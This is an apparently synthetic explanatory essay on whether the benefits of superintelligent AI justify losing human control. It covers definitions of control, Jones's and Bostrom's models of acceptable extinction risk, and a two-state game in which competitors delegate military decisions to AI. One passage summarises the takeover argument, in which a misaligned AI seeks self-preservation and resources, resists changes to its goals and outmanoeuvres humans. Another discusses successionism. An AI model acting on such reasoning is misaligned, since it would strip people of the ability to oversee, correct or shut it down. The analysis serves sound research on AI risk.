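# Whether the benefits of superintelligent AI are worth the loss of human control over the future

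## What is gained by delegating to superintelligent AI, and what losing control means

Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field of thought. No such system exists yet. Those who expect one disagree about whether its benefits, which could include cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, would be worth the loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future.

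Suppose a government lets an AI distribute its medical research funding. Within a few years, the AI's choices produce more working treatments than any expert committee's did. Each grant decision draws on more evidence than a person could read in a lifetime, so officials cannot check it before it takes effect and can only watch the results. The finance ministry asks for the same arrangement for the national budget, and then the armed forces ask for it in air defence, where people die if the system waits for a human officer. Returning to human decisions would mean fewer patients cured, more money wasted and more soldiers killed. But each year fewer people can tell whether the AI still serves the purposes they gave it, or could do the work without it.

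### Superintelligence, alignment and delegation

The definition is close to one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where the fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It excludes Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, because Deep Blue could only play chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which achieve what no individual could but are too loosely joined to count as one intellect. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns against building such systems, defines superintelligence in practical terms as an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

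The hoped-for gains are inferred from the definition of superintelligence, not from observation. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a society with one superhuman researcher could soon have many. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop almost any technology that people can already foresee, from cures for disease and ageing to weapons capable of disarming a nuclear power. He also argued that people unsure how to value a set of outcomes could ask the superintelligence to estimate what they would have concluded after very long and careful thought. He thought it could help with ethics too, to the extent that ethical questions have correct answers that reasoning can reach. A better researcher may find better drugs, but trials still take years to show whether a drug works, and Bostrom did not estimate how much such delays would hold back the gains.

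An AI is aligned if its aims and conduct fit what people intend and value. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality for AI, distinguishes alignment from the control problem, which concerns whether humans could contain or deactivate a system more capable than themselves. Either problem can occur without the other; for example, a well-aligned AI could still be impossible to stop. Law offers limited help with controlling a powerful AI, because licences, liability and sanctions all depend on the state being able to compel obedience.

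Delegation means letting an AI carry out a task or make a decision while people keep the authority to withdraw it. A handover is a deliberate transfer to AI of authority over society's direction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery company that sets the routes and schedule but has no need to control how its drivers drive. The paper ranks goals from operational ones, which are procedural and fairly easy to check, through tactical and strategic ones, up to ideals, which are the reasons for having a strategy at all. Strategic goals are long-term and vague, and it is hard to show even afterwards that one of them was a mistake. A ministry that lets an AI choose which drug trials to fund has delegated. Governments hand over authority if they also let AI decide how much an extra year of life for an old person should count against one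 for a child, and what else society should aim for, and keep no way to take those decisions back.

### What control consists of

Human control here means people's practical ability to set goals for society and to contest and reverse decisions. Much of the literature uses a narrower idea, the ability to constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues think this leaves out the purpose of the constraint. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Winning the lottery doesn't count because nobody can do it reliably, and neither does having the sun rise tomorrow, because that will happen whatever anyone does.

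On this account, control has four requirements. First, somebody must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail or stop being worth having. Second, there must be a working control loop that repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. Third, the capacity to respond must match the size and frequency of the disturbances, a principle the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Fourth, the smaller goals that people or machines pursue along the way must serve the larger one.

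Humanity as a whole has no central authority or written objectives, yet it has met these requirements at least once. Scientists detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. In the medical case, the AI performs most of the loop by reading the evidence, picking the projects and moving the money. People count the resulting treatments and, on paper, keep the right to change the goal. But they would need to understand the reasons for a grant to contest it, and they would need someone competent to take the work back if they wanted to reverse course.

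People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives the example of a court that can no longer do its job because it is swamped with AI-generated fake evidence.

Some writers doubt that humanity has much control to lose. Chin and colleagues cite the argument that it never had control in the first place, and a related view in social theory that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. They reply that the disagreement is partly one of framing, because someone who understands how a system responds, and can intervene so that it reliably moves the desired way, has imperfect but real control. The recovery of the ozone layer supports their reply. Still, if people have only weak control over wars, markets and public opinion, they would lose less by giving it up than the phrase "loss of control" suggests. The philosopher Sven Nyholm separately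 questions whether control is always good to have, since control over others can amount to slavery, even though self-control is usually good.

### When the loss is permanent

This definition is so broad that it covers everyday events, such as a person missing a train or a government losing an election. Chin and colleagues therefore focus on whether control can be recovered. A truck that skids on a wet road may straighten out and arrive safely, or it may crash. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg opened five and it sank.

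Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask what would make such a loss final for the whole species. They keep three endings apart:

- extinction, in which no living human remains;
- irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation;
- permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction together with every realistic means of getting it back.

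A large, healthy and prosperous population can still be permanently disempowered. Delegating to AI or depending on it does not amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement.

This is a demanding standard for anyone who claims that a loss of control is permanent. If people have not regained control by some date, that doesn't show they never will. Anyone making the claim must explain why the realistic ways to regain it would stay unavailable. In the medical case, the last officials trained to judge a grant might retire, records might accumulate in a form that only the AI can interpret, and hospitals might come to rely on treatments that only the AI can supply, so that switching it off would kill patients. Each of these alone would leave a way to regain control with some sacrifice,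 but together they may leave none that a government would be willing to take.

Sienicki and Sienicki also write the risk as a sum. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, E any of the three permanent endings, and Q the probability of avoiding all three once the catastrophe has happened. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 70% chance of avoiding a permanent ending after it. The first term is then 3%. If there is also a 5% chance that people permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe, the total is 8%, and most of it comes from this second term. The formula only combines probabilities and comes with no estimates of them. But it shows that anyone who counts only disasters has set the second term to zero, usually without arguing for it.

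### Four outcomes

In this tradeoff, loss of control means the lasting loss of people's ability to set goals and to contest and reverse decisions. Control can be seized, lost gradually or given up voluntarily. Debates about losing it often conflate four outcomes that leave people in very different positions.

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Do they prosper? | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
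| Hostile takeover: a misaligned AI seizes power | Perhaps not | Unlikely | No, if the AI can resist |
| Gradual disempowerment: human influence erodes as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture | Yes, at least at first | Possibly, while the systems still serve them | Early on, and less as dependence grows |
| Chosen handover: people transfer authority deliberately | Yes, if the AI is aligned and stays so | Probably, on the same condition | Only if they keep a right of recall that works |
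| Replacement: artificial successors take humanity's place | No, or only as a remnant | The successors may | No |

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people argue about AI risk, lays out the case for expecting a takeover. In this argument, a far more capable AI pursues goals that do not fit human welfare. It seeks self-preservation and resources because both help it achieve those goals. Most possible goals have no place for humans, so the AI overrides or displaces them. A companion argument holds that people could not contest this, because a much more intelligent entity can predict and exploit them. Reversal also looks hopeless on this view, since an AI with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips in Bostrom's example, would resist any attempt to change it.

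Each step is open to challenge. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that not every capable AI must seek power, and that extinction needs a further mechanism that can reach scattered populations with differing dependence on infrastructure. MIRI's researchers, by contrast, expect human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like current methods.

Gradual disempowerment can happen through many delegations that each look sensible to the people who make them, without a hostile act or any single decision to give up control. A deliberate handover does involve such a decision, and its terms could include a right to take control back. This right would bind an aligned AI, which might never try to violate it anyway, but would be hard to enforce against a misaligned one. Bostrom also warned that people could get what they ask for and end up in a "false utopia" that seems desirable today but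 in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost.

Humanity's replacement by AI could be violent, or it could be peaceful and even welcome. Successionism, which the roboticist Hans Moravec and others have defended, is the view that this replacement would be acceptable or good. Sienicki and Sienicki class biological extinction as an existential catastrophe on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. They accept that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the classification.

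### Two ways of judging the outcomes

That disagreement is partly about whose good counts. A person-affecting view judges an outcome by what it does for people who will exist regardless of the choice. An impersonal view counts the value of all lives, including those that may never exist.

Suppose a superintelligence would probably cure ageing but might kill everyone. A seventy-year-old woman would be risking perhaps fifteen more years of life for a chance at centuries. A person-affecting view adds up the expected gains and losses for everyone now alive. An impersonal view also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, and if they are numerous enough, even a small risk of extinction outweighs the cure.

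The impersonal view is not always the cautious one. If artificial minds can have good lives, then on that view a universe full of them may be better than one that contains only us. On a person-affecting view, a replacement that kills or impoverishes living people is wrong, but there is much less reason to object to one in which people live long, comfortable lives and the next generation is artificial.

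Neither view settles what control is worth in itself. Bostrom suggested that if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share of them would guarantee each person a very long and very good life. People who judge a life by health and enjoyment may find nothing missing from it, even if no human ever again makes an important decision. Others think governing one's own future is part of living well, so they will consider its loss a harm even to people who prosper.

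### Early history of the question

Samuel Butler described this trade-off before computers existed. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, he applied evolution to machinery. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas, quotes his claim that humans "are ourselves creating our own successors" and his forecast that people would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to people. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) makes the choice explicit. People must either give up machines their civilisation depends on and accept much suffering now, or watch their own creations gradually supersede them. The novel calls the second future dishonourable but admits that many seem willing to accept this comfortable loss of control, on the grounds that humans would survive and probably be better off.

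Alan Turing took up this idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen each other's wits, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as Butler had described. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, proposed a mechanism. He argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Writers now usually discuss this as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. Good thought a machine that surpassed humans in this way would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

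In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take the gamble at some point. A superintelligence that arrives early and goes well could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both dangers in turn. He concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence as soon as possible, "with great care". This conclusion assumes that abstaining is not an option, and it leaves open what to do when haste and care conflict.

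The best-known analogy for this worry is the "gorilla problem", from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans choose to do. Russell asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are. The comparison fits disempowerment better than extinction, since gorillas still exist. It is less apt in another respect, because people can try to choose the objectives of the machines they build, while the gorillas' ancestors had no say in what humans would want. As Chin and colleagues summarise him, Russell therefore sees the central difficulty as aligning machine objectives with human values, not intelligence itself.

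## Formal models that weigh growth and longer life against extinction

Comparing the benefits of superintelligence with its dangers requires a common scale. For road safety, governments use money, asking how much people would give up to lower their chance of dying. The economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and Bostrom has since done a similar calculation in years of life. Both weigh the gains against the risk of human extinction, but neither counts the possibility that people survive and lose control.

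### Jones's stopping rule

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone how long to run an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and each year there is a chance d that it kills everyone. If humanity survives T years of this, each person goes on consuming c = c0 × e^(gT), where c0 is consumption today. The chance of surviving is e^(−dT). Jones sets the value of being dead at zero, so expected welfare is the chance of survival multiplied by u(c), the utility of that consumption:

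W(T) = e^(−dT) × u(c0 × e^(gT))

Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they do not change the best T.

Running the AI a little longer raises consumption by the fraction g. This is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. It also puts everything people have at risk, at a cost of d × u(c). The planner should stop when the cost catches up with the benefit:

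u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / d

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. That number rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and each year of life contains more of it. The planner therefore runs the AI until life becomes too valuable to keep risking extinction.

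Suppose utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If consumption, c, is 1 today, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c. Jones assumes that AI raises growth, g, to 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, and brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction, d. The planner stops when 6 + ln c equals g/d, which is 10. Consumption has then risen by a factor of e^4, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. The planner therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

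If d is 2% instead, g/d is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on. Jones made up both values of d and thinks either could be true. With logarithmic utility, the choice between running the AI for 40 years and never using it therefore depends on a difference in risk that nobody can currently measure.

### Why wealth alone justifies little risk

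Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so enough extra consumption can make up for almost anything. Economists more often assume that the value of extra consumption falls faster than logarithmic utility implies. The parameter γ measures how fast it falls, and is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for faster declines. With γ = 2, Jones's utility function becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. People today have a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7.

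The value of a year of life is now 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. With d = 1%, the planner stops after 4.5 years and accepts a 4% risk of extinction. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2% risk.

In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch and calculates the highest risk the planner should accept. If the AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, then with γ = 2, utility would rise from 6 to 7. That gain would justify a risk of up to one in seven if the economy otherwise stood still. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver part of the gain anyway. With Jones's discounting of the future and a 1% yearly death rate, this halves the limit to about 7%.

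Longer life changes the answer much more. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk that the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
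| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra purchases do. A lower death rate and a lower extinction risk both reduce a person's chance of dying, so the planner can trade one directly against the other. For anyone who accepts γ of 2 or more, the case for taking a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on medicine rather than wealth. It also assumes that death rates would never fall without AI. If ordinary research would halve them within a few decades, AI only brings that gain forward, and the acceptable risk is lower.

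Jones points out that poor people would accept more risk than rich people because they gain more from extra consumption. In his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same odds. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones acknowledges that their view could justify taking less risk.

### Paying to reduce the risk

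In these models the planner can only accept the risk or avoid it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, instead assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

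His rule for the share of income, s, to spend on safety is:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × extinction risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years of consumption for the value of life, the right side is 1.8%. For his main estimate, Jones assumes that half of a 1% risk is removable and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that part. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Across simulations with a wide range of assumptions, the best amount averages above 8% of GDP, even though he gives no weight to future generations. The least certain input is how much spending reduces the risk, for which Jones tried values from nothing to nearly all of the removable risk. If the risk is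 low and spending achieves little, the best amount is zero.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) models existential risk as rising with total consumption and falling with society's safety efforts. As people get richer, they care less about further consumption and more about staying alive, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", able to build very dangerous technology but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on guarding against it. Jones notes that faster growth could therefore be safer, because it shortens this period. The argument is harder to apply when AI is the source of both the growth and the danger, because it then works only if people get rich and spend the money on safety before the most dangerous systems arrive.

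### Bostrom's life-expectancy test

The medical gains that raise Jones's limits are also the basis of Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He takes a person-affecting view, which considers only what would be best for people now alive. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette.

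The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everyone at that level, people could expect to live about another 1/0.0007, or 1,400, years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

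This holds whenever x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40. The condition would then be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and x would have to be below 33%.

Bostrom's general formula also allows for quality of life. If m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after, launching is worthwhile when:

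x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Jones's limit is about 29% and Bostrom's is 97%, mainly because Jones only doubles life expectancy, while Bostrom multiplies it by 35. Bostrom's simple test also values a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Elsewhere in the paper, he discounts future years at 3% a year, which makes 40 expected years worth about 18 and 1,400 worth about 33. With those figures, the limit for a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom does not report this number, but it follows from his formulas.

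### How long to wait

Waiting could make the launch safer, but some people will die before it happens. Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, at a continuous rate r. If the risk would be p0 today, it is p0 × e^(−rt) after t years. The wait that gives the highest life expectancy is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

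If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, another year of research removes about 5 percentage points. A person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but this lowers their chance of benefiting from the launch by only 1.25 points, because an immediate launch would succeed only half the time. So waiting is worth it. Once the risk is down to about 19%, a further year removes only about 2 points, which no longer makes up for the deaths in the meantime. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50%.

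| Fraction of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Bostrom finds that long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate rate. Waiting is pointless if safety improves very slowly, and it soon becomes unnecessary if safety improves very fast.

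Discounting makes a long life worth less, so it favours caution. In the 10% case, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. But if life after the launch is also twice as good, discounting shortens the wait from 9.2 to 6.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Even an infinitely good life afterwards would only shorten the discounted wait to about 3.6 years, because people still have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Bostrom also allows for people who value each additional year less than the one before. Few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Allowing for this makes the best plan somewhat more cautious, though he uses a mild version of the effect taken from health economics.

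A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic, so Bostrom adds a model with several phases. Until a system capable enough to launch exists, researchers can study only weaker ones, and progress is moderate. Once they have the system, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In this model, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years, and it comes after the system exists but before people deploy it widely. Speeding up earlier development can even make sense, because researchers then reach this productive period sooner. Bostrom summarizes the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also run safety tests during the pause, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps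 passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than set a fixed date.

This advice depends on two of the model's assumptions. One is that approaching superintelligence is not itself dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares early and late safety research when each step of development carries its own hazards. Stronger models can make late research more productive, and its findings have less time to go out of date, but early findings protect more of the steps. If each unit of progress makes half of existing safety knowledge useless, only an eighth survives three units, which favours waiting. If knowledge lasts and the early steps are hazardous, early research is better.

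The other is that somebody is able to pause. Bostrom thinks the best pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are a few months. A government ban could last longer, but he warns that it could also push the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. If research on chips and algorithms continued during the ban, AI could advance dangerously fast once it ended.

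### Consent, distribution and the 97% limit

Bostrom's paper had a hostile reception. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #156 Part 2*, called it "highly disappointing". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never discusses consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He expects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

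Häggström also objects that the analysis counts how people's lives go but mostly ignores what they want. Many people want their families to flourish after they die, or humanity to continue, or the world to remain one they can understand. Bostrom considers concern for relatives, but his argument covers only people who are already alive. He argues that this concern roughly cancels out, because grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who would hurry for their grandparents' sake.

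Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a limit of 97% would allow a launch that was certain to kill just under 97% of people, as long as the rest lived for 1,400 years. Most people would call this an atrocity. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer it to a launch with a just under 97% chance of killing everyone, since the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom has replied that the formula is a test only of whether life expectancy rises, not of what risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected deaths are the same, and that such a lottery would leave people with extremely unequal lives. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but the formula includes none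 of them, so it shouldn't be used alone.

Bostrom argues that the old and the sick can't wait long and the poor have less to lose, so all of them should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour speed. He sets aside the question of who would receive the treatments. If one person in ten gets the 1,400 years and everyone else still has 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years. The formula then permits a risk of up to 77%, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

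Critics also question the options that Bostrom compares, since medicine might extend life substantially without superintelligence. Bostrom examines this possibility and says it could matter a great deal, but he does not estimate how likely it is. He calculates that if people were confident that a therapy would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would involve now. He has replied to critics that progress in longevity medicine has so far been slow. His formula also treats death as the worst outcome, but a few people could use a superintelligence loyal only to them to dominate everyone else, which many would consider worse.

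Bostrom's general defence is that he is working out what one moral view, the person-affecting view, implies. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that deciding which timeline is best overall would require considering factors he did not cover. He has told critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it could be part of a more plausible mixed view. He also argues that governments already care far more about their present citizens than about people who might live thousands of years from now. Häggström calls such disclaimers a kind of deniability clause and worries that policymakers will accept the conclusions and ignore the conditions.

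### Counting future generations

The results are very sensitive to this choice. In the case above, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, a purely person-affecting planner launches after about nine years, at a risk of 32%. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations, Bostrom's formula would allow a wait of about 22 years, by which time the risk would be 16%.

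On an impersonal view, the wait could be much longer. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. If humanity's future would last a million years and be equally good throughout, a century's delay loses 0.01% of it. Any cut in extinction risk of more than 0.01 percentage points would then justify the delay, even though people would die waiting. In a later paper, Bostrom claimed that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking that claim literally, and he has objected to basing policy on either extreme.

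Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this kind of reasoning would have the present generation accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that democratic governments cannot adopt it as policy. In their view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose argument Riley Harris outlines in *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, denies that small reductions in risk are so valuable. If every century carried a 20% chance of extinction, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add only one more. Cutting the risk now has enormous value only if later centuries will be much safer, for example because a well-behaved superintelligence protects people from other dangers.

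Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the one-off danger of launching superintelligence with the ongoing danger of other catastrophes. In his model, humanity should wait as long as the proportional increase in the chance of a successful launch from each year of safety research is larger than the yearly risk of being destroyed by something else. If that risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait while research raises the chance of success by more than 0.1% a year in relative terms. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent. He also found that selfish actors who want to survive should accept higher risks.

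Giving more weight to the future can also favour a launch. In Jones's second model, with γ = 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91% if AI also halves death rates, because every future generation gets the longer lives. If death rates stay the same, the lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. In a simpler case from Jones, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan, so the population also doubles. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would then accept a 50% chance of extinction. This again assumes that people can never gain the extra years without AI. If they could gain them a century later by safer means, a planner who barely discounts the future would have little reason to hurry.

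### Where control would enter

Both models count it as a success if humanity permanently loses control but lives long and well. Jones's planner gets the same welfare from a 55-fold rise in consumption whether people or machines decide what society does. Bostrom writes that the highest tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence is "plausibly as high as 100%", because such a system might leave people alive. So a launch certain to end human control could pass his test if enough people lived long enough afterwards.

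Yet the plans depend on humans keeping control of the AI. Jones's planner must be able to switch it off after T years, and Bostrom's must be able to hold back a finished system while researchers test it. The calculations assume this ability but assign it no value.

The simplest way to include loss of control in these models is to treat control as part of quality of life. Neither Jones nor Bostrom does this, so the figures in the table are new calculations using Bostrom's formula. Suppose that a successful launch always ends human control, and that this makes every later year half as good as a year today. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which launching now would still be better than never launching.

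| Life expectancy after launch | Quality unchanged | Quality halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% | 94% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | 44% | Never worthwhile |
| 60 years, no discounting | 33% | Never worthwhile |

If people have 1,400 undiscounted years ahead, halving their quality leaves the equivalent of 700, far more than the 40 they have now. If the launch carried no risk of death, people should refuse it only if losing control made life more than about 97% worse. With only 60 years ahead, the halved life is worth 30 years today, so people would do better to keep their 40. Discounting future years at 3% also makes refusing the better choice, even with 1,400 years ahead. The loss of control therefore seems minor only if superintelligence extends life enormously and people care about the distant future as much as the present.

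Halving quality of life is an arbitrary choice, and there are reasons to doubt that any fixed reduction could represent the loss of control. A lower quality of life does capture what people who want to govern themselves lose when they no longer can. But control also protects everything else in the formula. In using the figure of 1,400 years, Bostrom assumes that conditions stay good for as long as people live. If conditions got worse, people without control could not replace the system responsible.

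This second role belongs in the formula as a risk. Suppose that after a successful launch there is a 1% chance each year that life becomes worthless and nobody can fix it. People could then expect about 93 good years instead of 1,400, and the undiscounted limit would fall from 97% to 57%. At 2.5% a year, launching would never be worthwhile. Human control also carries risk, since governments start wars and make mistakes they cannot undo. An aligned superintelligence might make fewer such mistakes. The calculation depends on the difference between the two risks, which nobody has measured.

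Some objections to losing control are not about welfare. Citizens who lose the vote have a complaint even if the new government runs the country better. A lower value for quality of life could reflect how unhappy they were, but not whether anyone had the right to take the vote from them. Häggström's demand for consent is a complaint of this kind. No value of q1 would represent it, yet it could justify refusing a launch that raised everyone's life expectancy.

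Models like these are most useful for testing arguments. Jones shows that unlimited wealth does not justify a large risk of extinction if there is a limit to how much it can improve a life. Bostrom shows that people who care mainly about their own lifespans need not reject a 10% risk. But neither model provides an estimate of how likely extinction is. Jones invented his probabilities, and expert estimates vary too widely to settle the question. Both models also assume a single planner. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), such a planner deploys AI only when the expected gains to everyone exceed the expected losses, but among rivals, those most worried about each other's safety standards have the strongest reason to race.

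## Models and history of how competition can erode human control

A company or state may gain nothing by refusing to launch a dangerous AI system, because a rival can launch one instead. People could therefore lose control of the future through a series of competitive moves, even if no competitor wanted that result.

### A game between two states

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether AI may direct their air defences without waiting for an officer. If both keep officers in charge, each has security worth 10. A state that delegates alone reacts faster, so it gains 5 and its rival loses 5. If both delegate, these gains and losses cancel out. But once either has delegated, crises move too fast for people in either country to stop them, and each state loses 3. The table uses these invented numbers, with A's result first in each pair.

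| | B keeps officers in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps officers in charge | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| A delegates | 12, 2 | 7, 7 |

Suppose governments A and B are each deciding whether to delegate air defence to AI. Whatever B does, A does better by delegating. It gets 12 instead of 10 if B holds back, and 7 instead of 2 if B delegates. The same is true for B, so both delegate and get 7, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if neither delegated. Either government could believe that faster air defence isn't worth the loss of control and would still delegate. Two companies face the same choice if the one that drops human review can undercut the other.

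If losing control lowers each state's payoff by 6 instead of 3, delegating alone brings only 9, so neither state wants to go first. But if B has already delegated, A gets 4 if it also delegates and −1 if it doesn't. Joint restraint and joint delegation are now both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state believes the other will do. Reliable inspections could be enough to maintain joint restraint in this version, whereas in the original game both states would still want to cheat.

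*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a longer race of this kind, in which safe development moves a company forward one step per round and unsafe development one and a half. The company in the lead at the end takes the prize, but each unsafe round raises a company's risk of a setback that wipes out its winnings. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) considers two companies, each of which is either always safe or always unsafe. Each earns 59 points if both are safe and 68 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 121.6 and the safe one earns 5.4. An unsafe company keeps its points only if it avoids the setback, which occurs with probability p.

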